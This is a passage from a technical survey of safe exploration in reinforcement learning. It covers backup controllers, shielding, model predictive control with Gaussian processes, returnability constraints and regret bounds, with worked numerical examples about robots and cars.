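Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². It now needs 50 metres to stop, but the program still calculates with 5 m/s² and switches at 41 metres, so the car hits the obstacle at about 8.5 m/s. The program followed the rule correctly, but the rule relied on a wrong model of the brakes. A guarantee of this kind can fail whenever the backup's model of the dynamics is wrong.

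The engineers could include weaker braking among the plausible models. If they allow for anything from 4 to 6 m/s², the check requires 50 metres and the backup brakes at 51. With this extra caution, the car stops 11 metres early on a dry road. The engineers can use data to reduce that margin. A stop from 5 m/s takes 2.5 metres at 5 m/s² and 3.1 metres at 4 m/s², a difference they can measure in an empty yard. But slow stops provide little information about brakes that fade at high speed, so the engineers still need to know how braking at one speed relates to braking at another.

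### Plans that always end in the safe region

*Model predictive control* plans a short series of commands, carries out the first one, and then plans again from the new state. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, add the requirement that every plan must end where a backup can take over. They write the dynamics as

$$x_{t+1} = h(x_t,u_t) + g(x_t,u_t),$$

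where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the command, $h$ the engineers' model and $g$ its unknown error. A Gaussian process learns $g$ from data, and the proof assumes a known bound on the norm of $g$, as SafeOpt's proof does for its functions.

Koller and colleagues also assume a backup controller and a region $\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$ that is invariant under it. For a self-driving car, the backup could be a simple controller that keeps the car near the middle of its lane at low speed. The researchers acknowledge that such a controller and region are hard to find for dynamical systems in general.

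At every step the algorithm searches for a series of $T$ feedback controllers $\pi_0, \dots, \pi_{T-1}$ that satisfies

$$R_{k+1} = m(R_k,\pi_k), \qquad R_k \subset \mathcal{X}, \qquad \pi_k(R_k) \subset \mathcal{U}, \qquad R_T \subset \mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}.$$

$R_0$ is the current state, and each later $R_k$ is an ellipsoid that contains every state the system could plausibly be in after $k$ steps. The function $m$ computes each ellipsoid from the one before. It adds the Gaussian process's margin of error and an allowance for approximating a curved function with a straight line. $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ are the limits on states and commands.

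The ellipsoids tend to grow along the plan. Suppose each step multiplies the uncertainty by 1.5 and adds 0.1 metres. After four steps the robot's position is uncertain by 0.81 metres in each direction, and after five by 1.32. If the safe region extends one metre to each side, a four-step plan can end inside it but a five-step plan cannot. Feedback helps because each controller corrects the deviations it measures. If it reduces the multiplier to 0.8, the uncertainty never exceeds half a metre.

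If the search finds no acceptable plan, the algorithm continues with the previous one. With $T = 4$, suppose it found the plan $(\pi_0, \pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3)$ and carried out $\pi_0$. If the next search fails, it uses $(\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \text{backup})$, and if the one after that also fails, it uses $(\pi_2, \pi_3, \text{backup}, \text{backup})$. The old plan still leads into the safe region, and the backup keeps the system there for as long as necessary. The system therefore stays safe even when a search fails, which matters because the search problem is hard and a solver may miss a plan that exists.

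The theorem is that a system starting in $\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$ stays within all its limits at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof is the induction above. As in SafeOpt, $\delta$ bounds the probability of any violation during the entire run.

A plan that has to return soon may do the task poorly. Koller and colleagues therefore let the algorithm also compute a longer plan for performance. This plan can use any model, but it must begin with the same command as the return plan. The car can then prepare for a turn several seconds ahead while its return plan covers only the next moments.

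Koller and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright, and scored it by how much it learned about the dynamics. The backup controller first collected 25 readings inside the safe region. With plans of one step, the system could go only one step outside the region and soon stopped learning much. Plans of four steps worked best, and at five steps the growing uncertainty made the algorithm too cautious. The researchers drew the safe region conservatively inside the true region of attraction, which nobody would know for a real machine. They also used a fixed value of 2 for the width of the intervals instead of the theorem's formula.

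### Shielding an arbitrary policy

In Koller and colleagues' scheme, a planner chooses the commands by optimising over linear feedback controllers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses a separate learner, which can be any neural network, and puts a *shield* between it and the machine. The shield predicts what would happen if the learner chose the current action and a linear backup controller chose the next $N$. If the predicted ellipsoids stay within the limits and the last one lies in the backup's invariant set, the learner acts; otherwise, the backup acts.

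The system is subject to random disturbances and sensor noise, so a prediction can fail even if the model is exact. Goodall therefore sets a permitted risk $\epsilon_t$ for each step and adds the risks up:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{no violation in } T \text{ steps}) \ge 1 - \sum_{t=0}^{T}\epsilon_t.$$

In a run of 1,000 steps with a risk of 0.0001 each, the guaranteed probability of staying safe throughout is about 90%. For runs of unlimited length, the permitted risk per step has to shrink over time so that the sum of the risks stays finite.

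The shield computes its ellipsoids with formulas, which makes very small risks affordable. A shield that estimated the risk by random sampling would need far more computation. For a risk of 0.00001 per step and 99% confidence, the formula that Goodall quotes for an earlier sampling method gives about 460,000 simulated runs for every single check. (Goodall's own figure of 46,000 appears to be a slip by a factor of ten.)

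At each step, the formulas replace the true distribution of the next state with a bell curve of the same mean and variance, and the theorem makes the strong assumption that any remaining difference in shape is negligible. Imagine a car that stops in exactly 40 metres on 999 of 1,000 stretches of road but needs 60 on the last, which is icy. The matching bell curve has a mean of 40.02 metres and a standard deviation of 0.63, so it gives the car about a one in 100,000 chance of needing more than 42.7 metres. The real chance is one in 1,000, about a hundred times as high. Goodall finds that the distributions were roughly bell-shaped in most of the test environments, but a guarantee about very rare events depends on the tails, where it is hardest to confirm that the bell curve fits.

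Goodall calls the dynamics unknown, and the learner must discover them, but whoever supplies the backup controller and its invariant set must already know a good deal about them. For a simulated hopping robot, Goodall derived the backup from the simulator's equations, and the backup still had to act at every step.

In ten simulated tasks, the shielded learner had no violations at the end of training, but it had some early on, before the Gaussian process had enough data to make its error margins reliable. These early violations don't contradict the theorem, which holds only for a model that is already well calibrated, but safe exploration is supposed to prevent them. One way to avoid them is to let the backup collect the first data inside the invariant set, as Koller and colleagues did. The learner's own policy could still be unsafe at the end of training, so the shield has to stay on afterward.

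### A backup that is only safe from the start

The site's old delivery program looked like a poor backup earlier because its record covers only shifts that begin at the gate. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) show how such a policy can still serve as a backup. Their algorithm, SAILR, limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. It assumes that the backup is safe with high probability from the initial state, but does not require this from every state.

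For each state $s$ and action $a$, let $Q(s,a)$ be an estimate of the probability of eventual failure if the system takes $a$ now and follows the backup, $\mu$, from then on. Failures further in the future count for less, by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. (This $\gamma$ is a discount factor, unrelated to the information measure in SafeOpt's formula.) The backup takes over if

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

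where $Q(s,\mu)$ is the estimate if the backup also chooses the current action, and $\eta$ is a small threshold. The rule compares risks instead of asking for an absolutely safe action. If bad luck puts the robot in a place where the backup is certain to fail, no action looks worse than the backup's, so the learner is free to try something else. A rule that required a low absolute risk would hand control to the useless backup.

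The safety proof rests on a standard identity: the failure probability of the combined policy equals that of the backup plus the expected sum of the extra risks taken along the way. If no single action adds more than $\eta$, then

$$\text{failure probability} \le Q(s_0,\mu) + \frac{\min\{\sigma + \eta,\, 2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $s_0$ is the initial state and $\sigma$ measures how far the estimates may err on the optimistic side. With exact estimates and $\eta = 0$, a backup that fails in 1% of runs gives a learner that fails in at most 1%. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a threshold of only 0.001 raises the limit to 11%, because the learner may take the extra risk about a hundred times. Errors in the estimates accumulate in the same way. If an otherwise sound $Q$ is off by up to 0.001, the limit rises by about 20 percentage points.

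So the backup can be unsafe in many states, as long as someone knows which ones. The theorem's condition on $Q$ applies to every safe state and every action, including states in parts of the site that the old program never visited. Wagener and colleagues suggest refining the estimates as data come in, which improves them in states the learner has visited.

The backup is explicitly not assumed to earn much reward, and none of the safety proofs in this section depends on it doing so. A braking routine delivers no loads, but it only has to act when the learner's proposed action fails the check. Once the robot has stopped near the edge and the learner proposes to reverse, the check passes and the learner regains control. Because the learner earns the reward, a backup that is useless at the task can still be entirely adequate for safety.

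SAILR also trains the learner to do without the backup. In the training data, every takeover appears as the end of the run, with a penalty of 1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then learns to avoid takeovers, and the finished policy is nearly as safe on its own as the backup. Its loss of reward compared with the optimal policy is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P + \varepsilon,$$

where $P$ is the (discounted) probability that the rule would interrupt the optimal policy, and $\varepsilon$ is the error left over from training. If rewards are at most 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible total is 100. With $P = 1\%$, the first term is 2. With $P = 50\%$ it is 100, and the bound guarantees nothing.

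### Tracking the cost so far

SOOPER, the algorithm that Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, propose, keeps the expected cost of each run within a budget $d$. Its backup is a safe baseline policy, which they call a *policy prior*, for instance a cautious policy from a simulator or from recorded data. The learner acts as long as

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

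Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost of the run so far, and $Q_n$ is a cautious estimate of the remaining cost if the system takes action $a_t$ and the prior policy then finishes the run.

Ignoring discounting, suppose the building-site robot has a budget of 10 units of damage per shift and has used 4. The learner proposes a shortcut that would cause 3 more units, after which the prior policy could finish the shift while adding only 2. The total of 9 is within the budget, so the robot takes the shortcut. With 7 units used, the learner proposes another shortcut that would cause 2 units, and finishing the shift would again add 2. The total would be 11, so the prior policy takes over. Because the rule counts the damage actually done during the run, a robot that has been careful so far can take actions that the prior policy would never take.

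$Q_n$ has to be at least as high as the prior policy's cost under the worst plausible model. Instead of searching for that model, as ActSafe does, SOOPER uses the average prediction and adds a penalty at each step, equal to the model's uncertainty times

$$\lambda = \bar{C}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{k})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $k$ is the number of state dimensions, $\beta$ the width factor of the confidence intervals, $\sigma$ now the size of the noise, and $\bar{C}$ the larger of the highest cost per step and a bound on the kernel. This is easy to compute but very cautious. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $k = 4$, $\beta = 2$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\bar{C} = 1$, $\lambda$ is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 at every step then adds 594 to the estimate, although no run can cost more than 100.

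Under the safety theorem, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof by induction tracks the cost so far plus the prior policy's worst-case expected cost from the current state. This sum is below $d$ at the start. A learner's action passes the check only if it keeps the sum below $d$, and handing over to the prior policy should not increase the sum.

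That last step is sound if each action has a predictable outcome, but the published proof has a gap when outcomes are random. It treats the average cost over all possible next states as a limit on the cost from the state that actually follows. Suppose the budget is 10 and the learner proposes to cross soft clay. Half the time the robot gets through at no cost, and half the time it gets stuck and the prior policy needs 18 units to free it. The expected cost is 9, so the rule allows the crossing. If the robot gets through, it has used none of the budget, so the rule then allows another action that costs 9. The average over both outcomes is $0.5 \times 18 + 0.5 \times 9 = 13.5$, which exceeds the budget even though the model is exact. Deducting each action's expected extra cost over the prior policy from the budget, much as SAILR's proof adds up extra risk, would close the gap. The crossing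 would then use 9 of the 10 units whether or not the robot got stuck. SOOPER stayed within its budgets in simulation and on a real race car, so the gap may matter little for systems with modest noise.

Wendl and colleagues also bound the regret over $N$ episodes, which SAILR's analysis does not do. The learner trains inside its own model of the world. A simulated run ends where the prior policy would take over, and the learner receives the lowest reward that the prior policy could plausibly earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid takeovers when it can do better itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states makes it explore, so SOOPER needs no separate phase of exploration without reward like ActSafe's. The theorem gives

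$$\mathrm{Reg}(N) \le \mathcal{O}\!\left(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\right),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the most that the data could reveal about the dynamics. For very smooth dynamics, $\Gamma$ grows only logarithmically and the average loss per episode approaches zero. If $\Gamma$ grows faster than about $N^{1/7}$, the bound grows faster than $N$ and promises nothing.

The proof splits the regret into two parts. The first is the learner's loss in the simplified problem where runs end at a takeover, and the second is the loss the optimal policy would incur if SOOPER's rule supervised it. Wendl and colleagues argue that the second loss fades because the optimal policy is safe, so the rule interrupts it less often as the model improves. Random outcomes complicate this argument too, because a policy that meets the budget on average will exceed it in some unlucky runs, and the rule can interrupt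 it in those runs however good the model is.

### How good the prior policy has to be

Wendl and colleagues assume that the prior policy satisfies the budget under all dynamics in the initial set of plausible models. They also assume that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected cost from *every* state under the true dynamics is no higher than that of the optimal safe policy.

The safety induction needs only the first part of the assumption, since it begins with the prior policy's worst-case cost from the starting state. The second part matters for the regret. Suppose the best delivery route includes a narrow bridge, which the optimal policy can cross at a cost of 1. The prior policy has never used the bridge and would cause 20 units of damage if it had to take over halfway across. With a budget of 10, the rule forbids the bridge. A perfect model would not change this, because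 the rule depends on what the prior policy would do on the bridge, and the prior policy does not improve. The robot would lose the same reward every shift, so its regret would grow in proportion to $N$. The second part excludes this case by requiring the prior policy to be as safe on the bridge as the optimal policy.

This condition is demanding for a policy that is meant to be cautious and need not perform well. An engineer also cannot check it directly, because doing so requires the optimal policy, which the learner has yet to find. A policy that minimises expected cost from every state would satisfy it automatically, and for a robot that can stop anywhere without harm, stopping is such a policy. A policy trained on recorded drives is less likely to satisfy it, because the recordings contain few states away from the usual route.

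SAILR omits the second part. On the bridge, its rule would interrupt the optimal policy in every run, and the term with $P$ would make its bound too large to guarantee anything. Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR gives no formal conditions under which such interruptions eventually stop. Their own assumption provides such a condition, but it requires the prior policy to be safe in places that neither it nor the learner has ever visited.

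## Requiring that every step can be undone

A backup controller protects the learner only where someone has already worked out how the controller behaves. The learner can instead check before each step whether it could get back afterwards, and skip the step if it can't find a way. Moldovan and Abbeel compare this to how a novice learns to fly a model helicopter. The novice lifts it barely off the ground, sets it down again, and practises steering only at heights from which it would still land safely if switched off.

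The main argument for defining safety this way is that nobody has to list everything that could go wrong. A robot that has snapped an axle cannot drive back to the gate, and neither can one that has run its battery flat in a far corner of the site, so the same test rules out both. A mistake that can be undone loses at most the time it takes to get back. Much of the theory of exploration depends on this limit, though papers on it usually don't mention safety.

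### How exploration proofs put a price on mistakes

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents UCRL2, an algorithm that makes no attempt to avoid danger. It keeps a set of plausible models, picks the one with the highest achievable reward, and follows the best policy for that model. Once it has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state, it updates the set and plans again. The algorithm favors an unexplored track because at least one plausible model has a depot at the end.

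This optimism is affordable if the learner can get from anywhere to anywhere. The *diameter* $D$ of an MDP is the longest average journey between two states, if the learner uses the fastest policy for each journey:

$$D = \max_{s,s'} \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\right].$$

A finite MDP is communicating exactly when its diameter $D$ is finite. In an MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, UCRL2's regret after $T$ steps is at most of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$ with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors.

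The proof in the conference version, by Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, uses recoverability in one place. The highest total reward the robot could expect over the next thousand steps differs by at most $D$ between starting on the floor of the pit and starting at the depot, because the robot could drive from the pit to the depot, miss about $D$ steps' worth of reward, and carry on from there. So if the learner misjudges the probabilities of the next state by a total of $e$, it loses at most about $eD$ in reward. After $N$ trials of an action in a state, $e$ is around $\sqrt{S/N}$. Adding up these losses over $T$ steps, shared among $SA$ pairs of states and actions, gives the bound $D \cdot \sqrt{S} \cdot \sqrt{SAT}$.

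If the pit has a crumbling exit that lets the robot out with probability 0.001 per step, $D$ is at least 1,000. A less reliable exit makes $D$ larger, and with no exit $D$ is infinite and the theorem gives no finite bound. Better algorithms can't remove this dependence, since Auer and colleagues also prove that for any learner there is an MDP that forces a regret of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) reduces the factor $D$ to $\sqrt{D}$ for a variant of UCRL2, so the upper and lower bounds now grow with the diameter at the same rate.

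These theorems describe how regret grows, but they are poor predictions of how much a particular robot would lose. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives the bound with its constant, $34DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}$. For a site with $S = 50$ states, $A = 4$ actions, a diameter of $D = 20$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound drops below $T$, the most the robot could lose, only after about 130 billion steps, which would take over 400 years at ten steps a second.

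Later work relaxed the assumption slightly. *REGAL* (2012) covers *weakly communicating* MDPs, which may also contain states that the system will leave for good, whatever it does, such as a one-way entrance. A pit that the robot can enter but cannot leave still violates the condition.

The word *ergodic* causes confusion here because it has two meanings. Moldovan and Abbeel use it as a synonym for communicating, so *some* policy has to connect any two states. Auer and colleagues use the stricter sense from the theory of Markov chains, in which *every* policy eventually reaches every state. A site with two depots and a good road between them is communicating but not strictly ergodic, because a robot that always stays put never sees the second depot. The difference matters for safety because under the strict assumption even a badly programmed robot would eventually wander out of the pit, whereas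 in a communicating MDP it has to find the way out.

### One return policy for every plausible model

Moldovan and Abbeel complain that almost all work on exploration presents ergodicity as a harmless technicality, although most physical systems would break long before they had explored much. Their remedy is to restrict the learner to policies that preserve it with a chosen probability $\delta$. (In their notation, $\delta$ is the required probability of success, and not the permitted probability of failure.) An outbound policy $\pi_o$ is *$\delta$-safe* if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

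$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\, \mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}\big[B_{s_0}\big] \Big] \ge \delta.$$

The robot leaves its home state $s_0$ under $\pi_o$. At the recall time $T$, it is in state $S_T$ and switches to $\pi_r$. $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if it gets home and 0 if it doesn't. The two inner expectations average over random outcomes within one model, which has transition probabilities $P$. The outer expectation $\mathbb{E}_\beta$ averages over all plausible models, weighted by the learner's belief $\beta$.

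The definition is weaker than it looks because the recall time is random. At each step, the operator recalls the robot with probability $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the recall comes at step 400 or later in only 1.8% of cases, so a policy that is certain to drive into the pit on step 400 can still be 0.98-safe. The algorithm avoids this problem by planning again after every step, but each time it also makes the robot's current position the new home. The level $\delta$ then applies to each plan separately, so the risks can accumulate. If fifty plans each carried an independent 2% risk, the robot would survive all of them only 36% of the time.

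Moldovan and Abbeel reject three simpler definitions. One is a list of safe states and actions, which fails because a safe policy and an unsafe one can share an action. In the small MDP mentioned earlier, two such policies share an action, yet the safe policy meets a safety level of 0.8 and the unsafe one is certain to reach a dead end.

The formula also uses a single return policy for all the plausible models, because a way back can exist in every model without the robot knowing which one to take. Suppose a robot is in a quarry with two ramps, one of which would collapse under it, and it cannot tell which. A return route exists in both models, but the robot has to pick a ramp and has an even chance of picking the wrong one.

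Averaging the models before checking for a way back fails too. Suppose a muddy ramp either always holds or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt to climb it succeeds half the time, so the probability that a robot is still stuck after ten attempts is about one in a thousand. The real probability is one half.

Enforcing the correct definition exactly is intractable in general. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into the problem of getting a robot home. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "U or V or not W", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of them. The robot's route home in effect passes through one room per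 clause. Each room has three doors, and each door opens only if its part of the clause is true, so the robot has a chance of getting home only if some assignment opens a door in every room. Planning room by room does not work because the same variables control doors in different rooms. Excluding such links between places would make the problem easier but defeat the purpose, because a robot that learns nothing about one place from another can only discover danger by driving into it.

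Their algorithm instead enforces a stricter condition that it can check. It does use the averaged model, with transition probabilities $p$, but adds a negative correction wherever the plausible models disagree:

$$\sigma_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\min(0,\; P_{s,a,s'} - p_{s,a,s'})\big].$$

If a ramp holds in 95% of the plausible models, the correction is $-2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = -0.095$ for each attempt. The score $v$ of a robot that keeps trying satisfies $v = 0.95 + 0.05v - 0.095$, so $v = 0.9$, compared with a true probability of 0.95. The method therefore estimates the risk of failure as 10% when it is really 5%, and Moldovan and Abbeel saw the same factor of two in their tests. The even-odds ramp scores zero. The robot will therefore turn down some trips that meet the real definition, but any trip it accepts does meet it.

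With this correction, the problem splits into two standard ones that linear programming can solve. The algorithm first finds the best return policy, which gives every state a score, and then finds the outbound policy that explores the most while keeping the safety bound at or above $\delta$.

Moldovan and Abbeel first tried this on grids where each square has a height from 1 to 5. The robot can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. An ordinary optimistic explorer soon dropped into a hollow and got stuck. In randomly generated grids, adding the safety constraint increased the share of the map the robot uncovered.

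The second test used a height map of a 2 km by 1 km patch of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, and it had 15,000 steps. Its score was how much it reduced the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, of its height map.

| Required safety level $\delta$ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 |
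| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 |

The unconstrained rover quickly got stuck in a crater. A rover that checked for a way back in the averaged model, without the correction, did as badly even at a level of 0.98. These results show that caution need not slow exploration where mistakes are permanent. They don't justify choosing a low level, because they come from one stretch of terrain and at 0.70 the operator has to accept up to a 30% risk on each plan.

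### Safe, reachable and returnable

Solving a large linear program at every step is slow. SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, avoids this because the robot knows where every move leads and is uncertain only about a safety measure $r(s)$, which has to stay at or above a threshold $h$. Finding a way back then becomes a search on a map. Given a set $S$ of states that the robot may already visit, the algorithm defines three others:

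- $R^{\text{safe}}_\epsilon(S)$ contains the states that SafeOpt's growth rule certifies when the robot knows $r$ on $S$ to within $\epsilon$.
- $R^{\text{reach}}(S)$ contains $S$ and every state one move away from it.
- $\overline{R}^{\text{ret}}(R^{\text{safe}}_\epsilon(S), S)$ contains the states from which the robot can get back to $S$, in any number of moves, through certified states only.

The robot may extend its territory to the states that lie in all three:

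$$R_\epsilon(S) = R^{\text{safe}}_\epsilon(S) \cap R^{\text{reach}}(S) \cap \overline{R}^{\text{ret}}\big(R^{\text{safe}}_\epsilon(S), S\big).$$

In this example, a robot moves along five positions in a row, one metre apart, with safety values of 3, 3, 3, 1.5 and −0.5. The safety threshold is 0, safety changes by at most 2 per metre, and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The robot can move both ways between neighbours, except at a ledge between positions 3 and 4, where it can drop down but not climb back up. It starts with $S = \{1, 2\}$.

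In the first round, position 2 certifies position 3, because $3 - 0.1 - 2 = 0.9$ is above the threshold. Position 3 is one move away and leads back to 2, so it joins the set. In the second round, position 3 certifies position 4 by the same calculation, and the robot can reach it in one move. But position 4 leads only to position 5, which can't be certified because it is two metres from position 3 and $3 - 0.1 - 4$ is negative. Position 4 therefore fails the return test, and the set stops growing at $\{1, 2, 3\}$. A robot that used only the growth rule would have dropped to position 4, which is safe, and stayed there permanently.

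Suppose that the values at positions 3, 4 and 5 are 4.5, 3 and 1.5, and that a track leads from position 5 back to position 1. The robot can then certify position 5 from position 3 as well, since $4.5 - 0.1 - 4 = 0.4$. The return operator works backwards from the known set. It adds position 5, which leads to 1, and then position 4, which leads to 5, so position 4 passes. The robot can drop down the ledge because it has certified the whole loop from above.

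Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot never visits an unsafe state and that after a finite number of measurements it has found everything it could reach by repeating this step. The states in the seed must be connected by safe routes. They tested the method on Martian terrain at the same coordinates, with one-metre squares and a rover that could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. The rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. A version without the return test quickly reached a spot it could not safely leave. Another version kept the return test but ignored the safety measure. It planned as if the ground were flat, so the return test wrongly passed every spot, and the rover drove over the rim of a crater.

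Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models*, drop the known map and the separate safety measure. For them a state is safe if the robot can be sure of getting from there to the initial safe set. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic and continuous: the same action from two states a distance $d$ apart leads to states at most $L_s d$ apart, and a similar constant $L_a$ limits the effect of changing the action. If the robot has seen action $a'$ take it from $s'$ to $s''$, then action $a$ from $s$ must lead somewhere within

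$$L_s\, d(s,s') + L_a\, d(a,a')$$

of $s''$. Every observed move gives such a limit, and the real outcome has to satisfy all of them. A new state becomes safe if, for some action, every outcome that remains possible lies in the safe set.

In one simulation, a robot jumps along a line. The ground is firm within 3 units of the origin, and beyond that the mud gets thicker until, at 9 units, the robot can no longer move. A jump of 3 units back from position 3 is known to land the robot at 0. Because $L_s = 3$, the same jump from position 4 must land within 3 units of 0, which is firm ground, so position 4 is safe even though the robot has never been there. This guarantee involves no probabilities. A robot that jumped at random got stuck after a few actions.

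Both of their simulations had one-dimensional states, and the number of states to check grows exponentially with the dimension. The continuity assumption also suits a building site less well than it suits mud. If two starting points a centimetre apart lead to places five metres apart, because one of them is just over the edge, $L_s$ has to be at least 500, which is so large that the robot could certify almost nothing.

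### Resets as hidden backup controllers

Much of the theory assumes that the agent can be reset, which removes the need to search for a way back. In Moldovan and Abbeel's formula, a reset is a return policy that succeeds from every state under every plausible model, so with resets every outbound policy is $\delta$-safe, even for $\delta = 1$. As a backup controller, a reset also needs no model, and proofs usually add no penalty for using it.

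All analyses in which each run starts afresh, including those of SafeOpt, ActSafe and SOOPER, assume that the system can be reset between runs. Their constraints still limit the harm within a run, but the run can end anywhere, such as at the foot of a ramp that the robot cannot climb. Someone then has to fetch the robot. An engineer who restores a computer from a saved copy relies on the same assumption.

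*Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach et al., 2018) has the robot do its own resets by training two policies together, one to do the task and one to return the system to its starting state. The second policy also learns to estimate how likely it is to succeed, and it takes over when the first is about to do something the second could not undo. This greatly reduced the number of manual resets in the experiments, but some were still necessary because a policy that is still learning how to return makes mistakes that a person has to correct.

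The emergency stop is similar. MASE, a 2023 algorithm by Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, lets the learner stop and return to the initial state whenever it cannot find a safe enough action. The safety guarantee depends on this stop working from any state in which the learner may need it. That is a reasonable assumption for a slow robot on level ground. But a car at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop, and a helicopter can be switched off safely only near the ground, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's example of a novice pilot. In these cases the stop is an ordinary backup controller, and someone has to work out which states it works from.

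### Learning in a single run

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, prove what a learner can achieve in one run without resets. The state and commands are continuous and have known limits, but the learner must discover the dynamics. As with Koller and colleagues, each plan must stay within the limits and end in a known safe set under every plausible model. Under at least one plausible model, the plan must also pass through a place where the learner is still very uncertain.

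The learner may never arrive at that place, because it cannot steer precisely through dynamics it doesn't know. The proof turns this problem into a source of information. If the learner knew the dynamics along its route to within $\epsilon_c$, and the noise were at most $\bar\eta$, then after $h$ steps the real route could differ from the planned one by at most

$$(\epsilon_c + \bar\eta)\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1}),$$

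where $L$ limits how fast two nearby routes can diverge. With both errors at 1 cm and $L = 1.5$, that is 16 cm after four steps. If the robot ends up further off course than this, it must have passed through at least one place where its model was poor, and it now has a measurement from there. If it stays on course, it gets close enough to the uncertain place to measure something new. So every plan improves the model, and since only a limited amount remains to be learned, exploration ends after a finite time. The allowance grows quickly when $L$ is above 1. After ten steps it is 2.3 metres, and the bounds worsen exponentially with the length of the plan.

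The probability that the system ever violates its limits is at most $\delta$, the permitted probability of failure. By the end, the learner can certify essentially every policy that is safe by a small margin and connected to its first safe policies through other safe ones. A second algorithm, SageDynX, explores only where it could affect the reward, and its final policy is close to the best for plans of a fixed length. SageDynX always has a route to the safe set but rarely has to take it, because it plans again from where it has just gathered data. In simulations of a drone and a racing car, its regret was about a tenth that of a learner that explored first and then optimised.

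Prajapat and colleagues present this as the first theoretical analysis to solve the problem. That claim can be true only for continuous systems, because Roderick and colleagues' analogy-based learner had already combined safety with near-optimal behaviour in a single run on finite MDPs.

They still require a bound on the norm of the dynamics, Lipschitz constants, and a limit on the noise, which also determines how small the final error can be. Above all, the learner must start in a safe set with a backup controller that keeps the system inside the set, with a margin, under every plausible model, making the set invariant. The learner must also be able to steer from any point in the set to any other within a fixed time without leaving it. UCRL2 requires the whole environment to be connected this way, but these methods require it only of a region that the engineers can choose. SageDynX's guarantee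 of good performance also requires the learner to know the dynamics inside that region almost exactly.

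## Accepting a limited amount of harm when no safe policy is known

When a new machine operates in an unfamiliar environment, there may be no known safe set, safe policy or backup controller. No learner can then guarantee zero violations from the first trial, so some researchers limit the total harm instead, proving that it stays below a fixed bound however long learning lasts.

One argument for accepting limited harm is that many constraints describe damage that adds up gradually, such as a robot scuffing its loads or a mobile network using too much power, and an operator can pay for a bad month. If the total excess is at most 500 units, it averages at most 0.05 units per shift over 10,000 shifts and 0.0005 over a million. Requiring a safe start may also just move the harm to an earlier stage. Luo and Ma's count of zero violations, for example, leaves out the training that produced their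 safe initial policy. A limit on total harm applies from the first trial. It is useful only if the system survives each violation, so it would not help the robot at the gate in the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

### Two algorithms and one margin

Liu and colleagues analyse learning with and without a known safe policy in the same setting, so the two cases can be compared to see how much knowing the policy helps. An episode has $H$ steps, each with a reward and a cost between 0 and 1, and there are $S$ states and $A$ actions. At least one policy, $\pi^0$, is strictly safe. Its expected cost $c^0$ is below the budget $\tau$ by a margin of $\tau - c^0$. The algorithm OptPess-LP receives both $\pi^0$ and $c^0$, while OptPess-PrimalDual receives only $c^0$.

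OptPess-LP counts how often it has tried each action in each state at each step of the episode. After $N$ trials its margin of error is $\beta = \sqrt{Z/N}$, where $Z$ is a logarithmic term. It then raises its estimates of both reward and cost:

$$\bar r = \hat r + \alpha_r \beta, \qquad \underline{c} = \hat c + (1 + HS)\,\beta.$$

The term $HS$ allows for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the raised costs overestimate the true cost of every policy, so any policy with a predicted cost of at most $\tau$ is safe. The learner uses linear programming to find the policy with the highest predicted reward among these, then runs it.

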